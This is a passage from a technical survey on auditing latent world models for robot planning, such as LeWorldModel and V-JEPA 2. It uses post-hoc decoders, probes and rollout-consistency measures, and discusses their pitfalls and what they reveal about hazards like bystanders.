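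The earlier vector might well give better pictures. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, generated images from both vectors in several self-supervised image encoders. Images made from the vector before the projector preserved even the pose and size of the animal in the photograph, while those made from the vector after it varied much more. Simple classifiers were also 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the later vector. Those projectors differ from LeWorldModel's, so the loss may be larger or smaller there. But an auditor who decodes the earlier vector could see a block angle that the planner has no access to.

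The decoder can be small. *H-JEPA* (2026), which builds a hierarchy of JEPA models, gives a typical recipe. The decoder has 256 learned queries, one for each patch in a 16-by-16 grid over the image. Each query attends to the latent state through four attention layers, and a final linear layer converts the result into the pixels of that patch. Training minimizes squared error for 25 epochs on most tasks. The frames come from a held-out set, so the latent state isn't judged on images the world model has already fitted.

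Bansal and colleagues trained one decoder for Push-T and one for TwoRooms, in which an agent has to go through a doorway to reach a target in the next room. Errors below are mean squared errors in thousandths.

| Decoder | Test frames | Decoder error | Mean-image error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | Episode split, 24,000 frames | 0.00597 | 1.93 | 324 |
| Push-T | Split by frame | 0.678 | 4.82 | 7.1 |
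| Push-T | 256 fresh frames | 1.28 | 4.73 | 3.7 |

The two Push-T rows show why step 3 requires whole episodes. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a decoder trained on frames 100 and 102 has practically been trained on frame 101 too. That probably explains much of the drop from 7.1 to 3.7.

The mean image is a necessary baseline because most of a typical frame never changes. A decoder that ignored the latent state and always drew the mean image would have a small pixel error. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the TwoRooms decoder is nearly exact. They find the Push-T decoder good enough to locate the block and the pusher, but too blurry for blur in its images to count as evidence about the world model.

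A decoder can have a high ratio and still leave out an object. Suppose the arm covers 2,000 pixels and the block 100, with equal contrast, and both appear all over the table. The mean image shows almost nothing of either, so its error is about 2,100 units per frame. A decoder that draws the arm perfectly but never draws the block has an error of 100, which gives a ratio of about 21. For any object that matters, an auditor should also compute the ratio over only the pixels around that object.

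### Large and small latent states

Post-hoc decoders also exist for much larger models. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video encoder from Meta and a version called V-JEPA 2-AC, whose predictor takes a robot's actions into account. To visualize its predictions, the developers used four-frame clips from DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings. They ran the clips through the frozen encoder and trained a decoder to rebuild each frame separately, then applied the decoder unchanged to the predictor's output. They attribute some of the blur in the decoded images to the decoder's small capacity.

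*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) fits a similar decoder to V-JEPA 2 for 100 epochs. It also fits one to features from DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, for 40 epochs on Push-T. DINO-WM plans over frozen DINOv2 features, so the same method can also turn its states into images.

These latent states give a decoder far more numbers to work with than LeWorldModel's do. RoboJEPA, a later Meta model for robots, represents each 16-by-16 patch of an image by 1,664 numbers. For a 240-by-320 image that makes 499,200 numbers, more than twice the image's 230,400 colour values. A decoder could very likely recover a recognizable picture from them, but even a sharp picture would be little evidence of which numbers affect the planner's choice. LeWorldModel has one number for every 784 colour values, so its decoder has to fill in most of the scene from what it learned about typical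 frames.

### Three rows instead of two

LePlanner is a learned controller that proposes a plan, runs it through LeWorldModel's frozen predictor and revises it three times. To show what the controller imagined, Bansal and colleagues could have put decoded predictions beside the real frames. They added a control row between them. Write $x_t$ for the real frame, $z_t$ for its encoded latent state, $\hat z_t$ for the predicted one and $D$ for the decoder. The rows are then

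$$x_t,\qquad D(z_t),\qquad D(\hat z_t).$$

The first row shows the actual frame. The second shows the same frame after encoding and decoding, with no prediction. The third shows the decoded prediction. The gap between the first two rows is decoder error, and the gap between the last two is prediction error. If the block is blurry in both the second and third rows, the predictor is probably not the cause. If the block is sharp in the second row but in the wrong place in the third, the predictor is the likely cause. *V-JEPA 2* presents its rollouts in the same layout.

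Bansal and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they attribute any difference between the first two rows to the decoder alone. As with Dreamer's context frames, the encoder may also have discarded something the decoder could have drawn.

The third row can also miss errors. If the decoder never draws the block's angle, a prediction with the wrong angle looks the same as one with the right angle. Bansal and colleagues therefore print a number they call drift for each step. Drift is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual latent states, and it doesn't depend on the decoder.

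In the TwoRooms example, the controller plans five blocks of five actions each. The second row follows the first throughout, so the decoder doesn't cause any visible disagreement. Drift is 0.101 in the first block and 1.85 or more afterwards. In the third row, the imagined agent stalls against the dividing wall, while the real agent passes through the doorway.

Those two figures are not directly comparable, because only the first block is complete. The other four contain fewer real actions and some padding, and the padding may account for part of the jump. The example is also a single rollout. Still, 1.85 is a large error on the planner's scale. In another TwoRooms illustration, three rounds of revision reduce the predicted distance to the goal from 1.30 to 0.19, in the same units as drift, so the error is larger than the whole distance that plan was supposed to cover.

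The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of the failure in the same frames. According to the figure's caption, the agent stalls at the wall, but the text attributes the failure to a predictor that wrongly moves the agent through the wall. Printing the agent's coordinates under each frame would show whether it crossed, and would be a good habit for auditors.

The episode succeeded anyway. The real agent finished 15.5 pixels from the target, just inside the 16-pixel tolerance, although someone who watched only the imagined frames would have expected it to end up in the wrong room.

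On Push-T the errors grow gradually, with drift of 0.009, 0.029, 0.040, 0.063 and 0.074 over the five blocks. The second row is visibly blurrier than the first, which is the decoder's own limit, and the imagined block stays close to the real one in the third. The numbers are less reassuring than the images. In the Push-T illustration of the controller's revisions, the final plan ends at a predicted distance of 0.030 from the goal, so the drift in the last block is more than twice the distance that the controller expects to have left. (Drift on Push-T and drift on TwoRooms come from separately trained encoders, so comparing one task with the other would mean little.)

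Without the control row, such details are hard to interpret. *Qantara* (2026), another JEPA study, decodes six-step rollouts and reports that the angle of the Push-T block and the orientation of a robot's gripper drift after a few steps. Its figure shows a decoded real frame only at the start. The drift may well come from the predictor, but the decoder could also be handling predicted states badly.

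### Which latent states to train on

A decoder trained only on encoded states may misread predicted ones. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero, with a latent state of only four numbers, on a task in which a car has to rock its way up a hill. They followed the same successful run twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and letting the predictor continue. The two paths occupied completely different regions of the latent space, and this happened repeatedly across experiments. A decoder fitted to the encoded states would therefore have had no training data from the region the predicted states occupied.

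JEPAs should suffer less from this problem, because they train the predictor to match the encoder's output. But LeWorldModel trains its predictor only one step ahead, so its predictions can still drift away from the encoder's outputs over several steps. One way to check is to measure how far each predicted state lies from its nearest neighbour among the decoder's training states, and do the same for encoded states from the test episodes. If the predicted states lie much farther away, the decoder is extrapolating beyond its training data.

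The obvious remedy is to train the decoder on predicted states as well, with the real future frame as the target. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) does this for a hierarchical version of LeWorldModel. Training starts with encoded states alone, then adds predicted states to the loss at half weight. On validation frames, the decoder's squared error is 0.0040 from encoded states and 0.0097 from predicted ones, about 2.4 times as much. Both sets of images score high on structural similarity, at 0.991 and 0.983 out of 1.

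This remedy makes the third row look better than it should. Suppose the predictor always places the block one centimetre short. A decoder trained on predicted states and real frames can learn to draw the block one centimetre further along. The image then shows where the block will really be, so the audit misses the error, but the planner still uses the wrong latent state.

Training the decoder only on encoded states is therefore safer for the three-row comparison, although some predicted states will decode badly. An auditor can also fit the second kind of decoder and look at where the two decoders' outputs differ.

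*Qantara* goes further and trains its decoder only on predicted states, while the world model is still learning. It blocks the decoder's gradients from reaching the encoder or the predictor. In that respect, its decoder resembles a post-hoc decoder, as does the detached decoder of Dreamer-CDP, but Qantara's decoder can learn to hide the predictor's mistakes in the same way.

### Looking at what the planner aims for

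Decoders can also show a planner's intermediate targets. In the hierarchical model of Caselli and colleagues, a high-level planner searches for an intermediate latent state, or subgoal, and LeWorldModel's ordinary planner then tries to reach it. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, the hierarchical model succeeded less often than the plain model (38.7 per cent against 52.7 per cent).

To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced the planner's subgoals with latent states encoded from real future frames. Success rose to 73.3 per cent, which showed that the low-level planner could follow good subgoals. When they decoded the subgoals the search had chosen, the images were diffuse and the block had no clear position.

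Measurements without images point to the same fault. Given the recorded actions, the high-level predictor had an error of 0.081 at the first subgoal and 0.216 at the second. With the actions the search chose, the first error rose to 0.347 and the second fell to 0.011. The search had found plans that scored almost perfectly at the end but went through a useless intermediate state. When Caselli and colleagues kept the search close to actions from the training data, the decoded subgoals became sharper. The success rate rose to 48.7 per cent, and to 64.0 per cent when the planner also kept to its first sequence of subgoals.

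The decoder had a limited role, and Caselli and colleagues don't claim more for it. Recognizable images from predicted states make it less likely that the latent state has lost all visual information. The images of the subgoals suggested where to look for the fault, which the experiment with real subgoals then located.

A model may still make good decisions when its decoded images are poor. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* decoded MuZero's rollouts in 2024 with a built-in decoder. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed legible for a few predicted moves, but the stones were blurry after 20. The Atari images were worse, and in *Breakout* the decoder failed to draw the ball even from an encoded state. The model had trained on rollouts of only five steps.

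MuZero still played well. More search made it stronger in both board games and made no difference in *Pong*. Very large searches, with thousands of simulations, reduced its score only in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman*. The paper attributes this to the search averaging the predicted values of many states, so that overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. In Gomoku, the search tree contained impossible positions, such as a stone on an occupied point. These decoded to a blur, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

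LeWorldModel's planner has less protection of this kind because it scores a plan only by its last latent state. A blurry last frame is therefore a more serious warning than a blurry position deep in MuZero's search.

### Blur or invention

An auditor also has to choose what the decoder should do when the latent state doesn't settle what to draw. A *regression decoder* outputs one image for each latent state. If it trains on squared error, the best it can do is

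$$D^*(z)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid z],$$

the average of all the images that would have given the latent state $z$, hence the same kind of blur as in Dreamer's images. A *diffusion decoder* instead draws a random sample from $p(x\mid z)$, the distribution of those images. Each sample is sharp, and the decoder invents whatever the latent state leaves open.

A regression decoder's loss function also affects what its images show. The V-JEPA 2 decoder in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* trains on absolute error, so its best prediction for each pixel is the median value, not the average. If the latent state narrows the block's location to three separate, equally likely places, each pixel in those places has a two-in-three chance of showing the table. The median is then the table, and the decoded image doesn't show the block at all.

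| Decoder | Image when the block could be in any of three places | What an auditor would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, squared error | Three faint blocks | A blur |
| Regression, absolute error | An empty table | Nothing, without the real frame |
| Diffusion | One sharp block, in a place that changes from sample to sample | Nothing, in a single image |

A decoder trained with squared error is the better choice for a first look, because its failures are visible. Blur is still ambiguous, since a small or badly trained decoder blurs things that the latent state does contain. But it can be a useful warning, as it was for Caselli and colleagues when their Push-T subgoals came out diffuse. A diffusion decoder might have drawn a crisp block there. Bordes and colleagues' diffusion decoder produced interpretable images even from a blend of two photographs' vectors, which corresponds to an unlikely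 mixture of features.

Diffusion decoders are attractive for large robot models because their images are much easier to watch. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained one on the frozen features of V-JEPA 2.1, encoding only every fourth video frame but requiring the decoder to produce all of them. A rollout with five latent states per second becomes a smooth video of 20 frames per second, and the decoder fills in the three frames between each pair of predicted states. If the gripper seems to slip and recover within a fifth of a second, the world model may not have predicted it. An auditor should mark the frames that correspond to latent states and judge contact only from those.

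The same study uses its decoder well when it compares world models of 0.3, 2 and 8 billion parameters. The models share one encoder and one decoder, so differences between the videos should come from the predictors. The larger models' videos preserve contact between gripper and object, which blurs away in those from the smaller models. This matches the models' behavior on a real robot, where only those with at least 2 billion parameters keep the gripper closed after grasping an object.

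In practice, post-hoc decoders can invent details. Hegde and colleagues report one that drew distracting objects in the wrong places. The next section uses probes to examine this case.

### Drawing several images from one latent state

The details a diffusion decoder makes up change with its random starting noise, and Bordes and colleagues used this to test what a latent state contains. They trained a decoder to predict the noise added to a real image, given the noisy image and the latent state. When the decoder generates many images from one latent state, whatever stays the same across them is probably in the latent state, and whatever varies is not.

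*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) fits a decoder to a JEPA for still images. That decoder works from an average over the whole image, so a planner that uses the full grid of patches would need a decoder for the grid.

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) extends the test to predictions. Its model, V-JEPA, predicts the features of masked regions of a video, and a diffusion decoder draws those regions several times. The decoder receives only the predicted features, not the visible surroundings. This precaution also matters for world models, because a decoder that receives the last real frame can copy the block from it. The block may then look constant even if the predictor has lost it.

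For the arm and the block, an auditor could draw 20 images from one latent state and measure the block's position in each. A handful of images isn't enough, because if the decoder picks left or right at random, three images will all show the block on the same side a quarter of the time, and seven will do so one time in 64.

A detail can also stay constant across samples because it rarely or never varied in the training frames. If every training frame shows a grey table, every sample will show one too, whether or not the latent state encodes it. If a block is red in nearly every frame, the decoder may draw it red 95 per cent of the time regardless of the latent state, and seven samples will then all show a red block about 70 per cent of the time.

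An auditor can check what a latent state holds by comparing the variation among images decoded from it with the variation between scenes. If the block's position varies by half a centimetre across 20 images from one latent state, but by 12 centimetres across images from different scenes, the latent state holds the position. If the colour varies in neither case, the test doesn't show whether the latent state holds the colour. To find out, the auditor can put a blue block on the table, encode that frame and see whether the decoded images show a blue block. This only works if the decoder's training data included some blue blocks, since otherwise the decoder may not be able to draw one.

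Bordes and colleagues also ran the generated images back through the encoder to check that each one returned to its original latent state. For each generated image, they ranked the 50,000 validation images by closeness to it and noted where the original photograph placed. The original's average rank was 1.00 for an encoder trained with the self-supervised method DINO, meaning it was almost always the nearest, and 5.65 for an encoder trained on class labels.

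This second check catches images that contradict the latent state but misses additions that the encoder ignores. For example, if the encoder ignores cups, a generated image with an invented cup will encode to the same latent state as one without it, and will pass. Sampling several images is more likely to expose the cup, because it will appear in some samples and not others. Neither check can detect information that the latent state holds but the decoder never learned to draw, such as the exact angle of the block, so finding it requires a probe.

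## Measuring which facts the latent state has kept

Probes test the latent state directly, one fact at a time. They can often show whether the state has kept a fact when the images are inconclusive, but they need the fact's true value, which a simulator provides automatically and a real robot doesn't.

### The limit on decoded images

Suppose the block is equally likely to lie on the left or the right of the table, so that knowing the side is worth one bit of information. As long as the decoder has no other source of information about the scene,

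$$I(Y;D(z))\le I(Y;z).$$

Here $Y$ is the fact, $z$ the latent state, $D(z)$ the decoded image, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how many bits one quantity provides about another. This is the data processing inequality. It holds because anyone who has the latent state can run the decoder and obtain the image, so the image can't add anything about the block. Diffusion decoders are under the same limit, since their starting noise has nothing to do with the scene. (Dreamer 4's decoder can also use earlier frames, so there the limit applies to the latent state and those frames together.)

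A decoder can draw a fact correctly even when the latent state has not kept it, by reproducing what was most common in its training frames. If a block lies on the left in 90 per cent of frames, a decoder that always draws it there is right 90 per cent of the time, but its images give no information about which side the block is on. An auditor who tests equal numbers of left-hand and right-hand scenes will see the decoder's accuracy fall to 50 per cent.

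The inequality sets only a maximum on what a decoder can show, and the decoder may show far less than the latent state contains. An auditor needs probes to find the rest.

### How to run a probe

1. Freeze the world model and take the vector that the planner uses.
2. List the facts to test before looking at any results. Include some that the task doesn't need, such as whether a person is near the table.
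3. Set aside whole episodes for testing.
4. On the remaining episodes, fit a linear probe and then a nonlinear one.
5. Score both on the test episodes.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with shuffled targets, so that each latent state comes with the facts of some other scene.

A linear probe predicts the fact as a weighted sum of the latent numbers, usually fitted by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) gives typical sizes: 50,000 latent states for training, 5,000 for testing, and a two-layer network with 256 hidden units. One latent state may not be enough to predict motion, since a still image doesn't show speed. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) therefore also predicts the change in a fact between two frames from the difference between their latent states. It splits its data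 by trajectory.

The usual score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the fact}}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A negative score means that the probe does worse than guessing the average. The score is easier to judge when converted back into physical units. If the block's position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an $R^2$ of 0.81 leaves a typical error of 4.4 centimetres, which may be more than the task allows.

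The shuffled control should score zero or below. A higher score means something other than the fact is helping the probe. But shuffling individual frames can't expose a leak between neighbouring frames, because it gives the neighbours unrelated targets. A stricter control swaps the targets of whole episodes, so the targets still change smoothly from frame to frame. If training and test frames then come from the same episodes, a flexible probe can memorize the swapped values and score well, which reveals the leak.

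### What a success and a failure prove

If a probe scores well on held-out episodes, the latent state contains information about the fact, but that information may be indirect. For example, if the arm touches the block in nearly every frame, the probe can predict the block's position from the arm's. Testing the probe on episodes in which the two are far apart would reveal this.

A large probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the latent state. But by the same inequality as before, no probe can create information about a held-out scene, so a large probe is acceptable for testing whether a fact is there at all. A small probe gives better evidence that the fact is easy to extract. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which ties video models to physical measurements, reports an advantage over an ordinary fine-tuned video model both with a nonlinear probe of about 2 million parameters and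 with linear probes of about 10,000 to 15,000 parameters.

Scores also hold only for conditions like those of the test. In *PDE-JEPA* (2026), linear probes recover the viscosity of a simulated fluid with an $R^2$ above 0.95 inside the tested range, but the score falls to −11.3 for viscosities far outside it. The drop may come from the probe's weights rather than the latent state, but an auditor couldn't rely on the readout in either case.

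Accurate probe readings also don't show that a model learned a quantity in training, because an untrained network can give them too. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) trained a JEPA on simulated two-dimensional fluid flow and compared it with several controls under criteria fixed in advance. One control was the same encoder with its random starting weights. A single direction in that untrained network's latent space tracked the energy of the flow with a correlation of 0.948, because energy is half the mean square of the input velocities. The trained JEPA beat the untrained network on three probe targets but failed the criteria for organizing its latent state around fluid quantities. A JEPA trained on artificial, non-physical motion gave better readings of the number of vortices than the one trained on fluid flow.

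An auditor needs the untrained control to claim that training taught the model about blocks, but not to claim that a fact is available to the planner, since information that survives random weights is still available. Neither claim establishes that the fact affects the planner's choice. Showing that requires an intervention.

A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because the latent state may hold the fact in a form the probe can't read. Suppose the latent state stores the block's position with the sign reversed whenever the gripper is closed. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, can't undo the reversal, but a small network that also takes in the gripper's state can. *Sub-JEPA* (2026), a variant of LeWorldModel, does slightly worse than the original when a linear probe predicts the angle of the Push-T block, but the gap closes with a nonlinear probe. When both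 probes fail, the fact may also be missing from the camera image. The auditor can test this by training a network to predict the fact directly from images, and can't attribute the failure to the encoder without that comparison.

### Rotation in LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on LeWorldModel. They report Pearson's correlation $r$, where 1 is perfect.

| Fact | LeWorldModel, linear | LeWorldModel, nonlinear | DINO-WM, nonlinear |
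|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: block location | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Cube: block position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Cube: block yaw | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.304 |
| Cube: gripper yaw | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.917 |

In the Cube task, a robot arm picks up a cube and places it elsewhere. LeWorldModel's latent state gives the cube's position almost perfectly but its yaw (rotation about the vertical axis) hardly at all.

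The poor results in the two yaw rows probably have different causes. DINO-WM's features contain the gripper's yaw, so the camera image shows it, and LeWorldModel has either lost it or stored it in a form that a small network can't read. Decoded images also lose the gripper's angle, which supports this. No model recovers the cube's yaw well, which may be because a cube with identical sides looks the same after a quarter turn. If the target distinguishes those four orientations, no encoder could recover it from one image. Replacing the yaw $\theta$ with the sine and cosine of $4\theta$, which are the same for all four, would test this. Symmetry is a simpler explanation than the one Maes and colleagues suggest, which is that compact latent states have trouble with fine rotation. DINO-WM also does poorly, although it represents each image with about 200 times as many tokens.

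Correlation can also make a probe look more accurate than it is. DINO-WM's linear probe for gripper yaw has a correlation of 0.828 but a mean squared error of 3.3, while guessing the average would give about 1. Its predictions rise and fall with the true yaw but have the wrong scale or offset. An auditor should ask for $R^2$ or the error alongside the correlation.

Good probe scores don't guarantee good planning. In TwoRoom, nonlinear probes recover the agent's position from both LeWorldModel and PLDM with a correlation of 1.000, yet LeWorldModel plans less well than PLDM. Maes and colleagues conclude that the predictor or the planning procedure is responsible, not information missing from the latent state.

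### Where to probe V-JEPA 2

The same fact can be easy to read from one layer of a large video encoder and hard to read from another. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2. One test used pairs of videos in which an object behaves normally or does something impossible, such as vanishing. Probes on the early layers were right about half the time, no better than chance. A third of the way through the network, accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent. It peaked in the middle layers and declined toward the output.

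In a second test, 392 short clips showed a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from a third of the way through the model, where $R^2$ reached 0.97. They predicted the sine and cosine of the direction, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same direction but far apart as numbers. The largest version of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing pixels, showed a similar rise in the test with impossible videos, but its smaller versions didn't do so reliably. Whether a model learns by reconstruction therefore doesn't determine whether it can distinguish impossible events, at least at the largest size.

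The decline toward the output matters most for an audit, because a planner that uses the encoder's final features may have less information than a probe on a middle layer suggests. The auditor should therefore probe the final features too. Joseph and colleagues also removed the part of the representation that one probe used, fitted another probe to the rest, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. For direction, this took about 40 to 50 rounds at the point where direction first became readable. An auditor who finds one set of weights that reads a fact may therefore not have found every place where the network stores it.

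Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, objects to using decoders and language models as inspection tools because they can add content from their own training. Liu instead sorts V-JEPA 2's features into eight clusters, without any labels, and measures how much the cluster reveals about the type of action in the video, which is between 0.036 and 0.117 bits. Liu compares this with a maximum of 3 bits for eight clusters, but a choice between two equally common actions contains only 1 bit, so the method recovers up to about 12 per cent of it. The differences between actions are statistically clear, but the low figures may reflect the coarseness of eight clusters more than any property of V-JEPA 2. The baseline was random noise, and Modgil's results suggest that an untrained encoder would be a harder test.

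### A comparison on scenes with distractors

In October 2026, Hegde and colleagues at NVIDIA compared models with and without reconstruction on the same scenes. They used Push-T and five robot-arm tasks (Lift, Can, Square, ToolHang and Transport), with about 200 human demonstrations each. They added moving objects with no effect on the task to every scene. Push-T had a dot and a sliding bar, and the arm tasks had two wobbling grey boxes larger than the objects the arm has to handle.

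The four models have between 41 and 43.4 million trainable parameters, and each was the product of five training runs with different random seeds:

- Dreamer copies demonstrations here and has no reward term, unlike DreamerV3.
- LeWorldModel is a widened version of the original.
- RecWAM is a world action model, which predicts future frames and actions together. It works on tokens from a separate, frozen network that learned to reconstruct the frames.
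- LeWAM, the team's own model, is a decoder-free world action model. Besides the next latent state, it learns to predict an earlier one, the action that connects two frames, and the demonstrator's next action.

The probes were linear. The task facts were the positions of the object and the agent or gripper, plus the block's angle on Push-T and the gripper's opening in the arm tasks. With shuffled targets, the probes' $R^2$ was zero or below for every model and task. In each cell below, the first number is the $R^2$ for task facts and the second is for the distractors' positions.

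| Task | Dreamer | LeWorldModel | RecWAM | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.56 / 0.03 | 0.54 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.00 |
| Lift | 0.46 / 0.81 | 0.26 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 0.86 | 0.42 / 0.00 |
| Can | 0.79 / 0.01 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.84 / 0.61 | 0.84 / 0.00 |
| Square | 0.70 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.87 / 0.61 | 0.90 / 0.00 |
| ToolHang | 0.76 / 0.23 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.00 |
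| Transport | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.00 |
| Average | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.00 |

On average, LeWAM's latent state keeps the task facts about as well as RecWAM's, without the distractors. Training LeWAM to predict the demonstrator's actions seems to help. When Hegde and colleagues removed this training, the score for task facts fell from 0.84 to 0.76 on Can and from 0.90 to 0.86 on Square.

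Dreamer's average score for distractors is 0.19, but Lift alone contributes 70 per cent of that, and the other five tasks average 0.07. Dreamer scores 0.81 on Lift and 0.01 on Can, although both tasks use the same camera angle, resolution and kind of boxes. The cause is unclear. On Can, a linear probe finds almost no trace of the large moving boxes, even though they cover so many pixels that any model trained by reconstruction should keep them. An auditor therefore can't infer from the training loss which objects a latent state contains, and has to measure this for each task.

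The zeros don't prove that the distractors are absent from the latent state, because Hegde and colleagues set negative scores to zero and didn't use nonlinear probes on these scenes. On Can, LeWAM's distractor readings still have a correlation of 0.20 with the true positions, so a faint trace remains. The models match in parameter count, but their latent states differ in size. Dreamer's memory alone has 1,536 numbers, four times as many as LeWAM's latent state, which gives a linear probe more inputs. The test set is also small, with only about 20 episodes per task (a tenth of 200 demonstrations).

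An average over facts can also hide a loss. LeWAM scores 0.81 on Push-T, where the task facts are the agent's two coordinates, the block's two coordinates, and the block's angle. If all five count equally, perfect readings of all four coordinates and an $R^2$ of 0.05 for the angle would also give 0.81.

Being able to read task facts from the latent state didn't ensure success at the task. LeWAM's policy completed Lift in 94 per cent of trials, where its score was only 0.42, and Square in 80 per cent, where its score was 0.90. When the planner searched over raw actions, every model's success rate fell to between 3 and 8 per cent. Hegde and colleagues got much better results by searching over the random noise from which LeWAM's policy generates actions, so that every candidate resembled something the policy would do. This raised success to 98 per cent on Lift and 87 per cent on Square, but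 success on Can was slightly lower than with the policy alone.

Hegde and colleagues fitted a decoder to a frozen LeWAM to check the latent state by eye. On Push-T, the images place the block correctly but blur its rotation, even in frames decoded directly from the encoder's output, and the distractors are almost entirely missing. On Lift, the decoder leaves out some distractor boxes and draws others in the wrong place. They attribute the misplaced boxes to the decoder hallucinating.

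The probe scores make that plausible. Two boxes appear in every training frame, so a decoder can learn to draw them without using the latent state, but it needs the latent state to place them correctly in a given scene. On Lift, the probe's readings still correlate with the true positions at 0.16, so the decoder may have been using weak position information. To check, one can compare where the decoder draws the boxes with their true positions in a few hundred frames. If the two are unrelated, the decoder is drawing boxes because it learned to in training, not because it reads their positions from the latent state.

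### When the missing fact is a hazard

Hegde and colleagues count the missing distractors as a success, and for some audits they are right. If LeWorldModel's latent state holds nothing about a person beside the table, the planner can't respond to that person, because neither the predicted states nor their distance from the goal can depend on where the person stands. An auditor whose probe fails to find the person can then conclude that the robot will avoid the person only by luck. A model that keeps everything can be more misleading, because an auditor who sees the person in a decoded image may assume that the planner takes the person into account.

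This argument requires the latent state to be the planner's only source of information, so it fails if the policy also receives the camera image. It also requires good evidence that a fact is absent from that state, and a linear probe's score of zero isn't enough.

The opposing argument is based on what the overseer needs. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of risks and defences, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature can be irrelevant to reward and still matter for safety. Two situations may offer the same reward but differ in a feature that determines which action is safe. In their example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. If the model's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. A delay in execution may then leave too little time to stop. The minimum evidence they list for the internal state is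 probes, interventions, and a measure of how many hazards the state retains.

The arguments don't really conflict, because the first is about what a planner will do and the second is about whether that is acceptable. Most of the confusion comes from the word "irrelevant", since no decoder-free loss in the comparison measures relevance to people. LeWorldModel's loss favours whatever is predictable. *H-JEPA* includes an experiment in which a distracting dot moves smoothly but jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. At the lowest level of the model, one prediction covers 5 steps, with a 13 per cent chance of a jump. At the fourth level, it covers 40 steps, with a 68 per cent chance. The dot's position becomes harder to read at higher levels, while the agent's position stays readable. The position of a bystander who walks about unpredictably may become harder to read in the same way,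 even though the robot could hit them.

The same pressure can remove information that is clearly relevant. On DROID's recordings, where the room changes between episodes, a LeWorldModel trained in the ordinary way kept the background, which is easy to predict, and dropped the robot arm. Planning failed completely until the developers added a loss term that required the robot's actions to be recoverable from the latent states.

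A latent state may also lose the colour of a warning light. Maes and colleagues measured LeWorldModel's surprise, the gap between its prediction and the encoder's output for the next image. Surprise rose significantly in all three test environments when an object jumped to a random place, but the rise was smaller and not significant when an object changed colour. A warning light turning from green to red is also a colour change, and usually a small one. Low surprise at such a change is a good reason to probe the latent state for the light's colour, though it doesn't prove that the colour has been lost.

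Hegde and colleagues' distractors were in every training scene, so their results provide little evidence about objects that first appear after training. An auditor who cares about bystanders has to collect scenes containing people in varied positions and clothing. Accuracy can mislead because such scenes are rare in operation. If a person is present in one frame in a hundred, a probe that always outputs "nobody" is 99 per cent accurate but detects no one. The useful figures are the share of scenes with a person in which the probe detects one, and how often it gives false alarms. A probe that scores perfectly on a few dozen scenes may still miss people occasionally.

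If the person is missing from the latent state, a safety monitor that works from the same latent state won't help. The data processing inequality applies to monitors as well as decoders, so the monitor needs its own access to the camera or another sensor.

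## Comparing imagined futures with what then happens

An auditor can test the predictor directly by carrying out the actions and comparing the predicted outcome with the real one. A probe doesn't test this, because it only shows which facts a latent state holds at one moment, and a predictor that starts from the block's exact position may still be wrong about where a push will send it. The comparison requires a simulator or a robot but no decoder, because the encoder can turn the real outcome into a latent state, which the auditor can compare numerically with the predicted one.

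### What a faithful model has to do

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define when a latent world model is *faithful*. Let $f(s,a)$ be the real state that follows from state $s$ and action $a$, let $\hat f$ be the predictor, and let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the encoder produces when the world is in state $s$. The model is faithful if

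$$\hat f(r(s),a)=r(f(s,a))\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(s)\neq r(s')\ \text{whenever}\ s\neq s'.$$

The first condition is that encoding the scene after the real block is pushed must give the same latent state as encoding the scene before the push and using the predictor to apply the push. The second is that two different arrangements of the table must get different latent states. This second condition is much stricter than value equivalence, which allows a model to leave out a cup that doesn't affect the reward. A model can therefore plan well without being faithful.

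*Latent rollout consistency*, or LRC, measures how nearly a model meets the first condition. The model encodes the start of each test episode $e$ and then predicts $H$ steps ahead using the recorded actions, which gives $\hat z_{e,H}$. The encoder's result for the real observations up to that step is $z_{e,H}$, and $\bar z_H$ is its average over all episodes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compute an $R^2$ for each latent number and weight it by variance, which comes to

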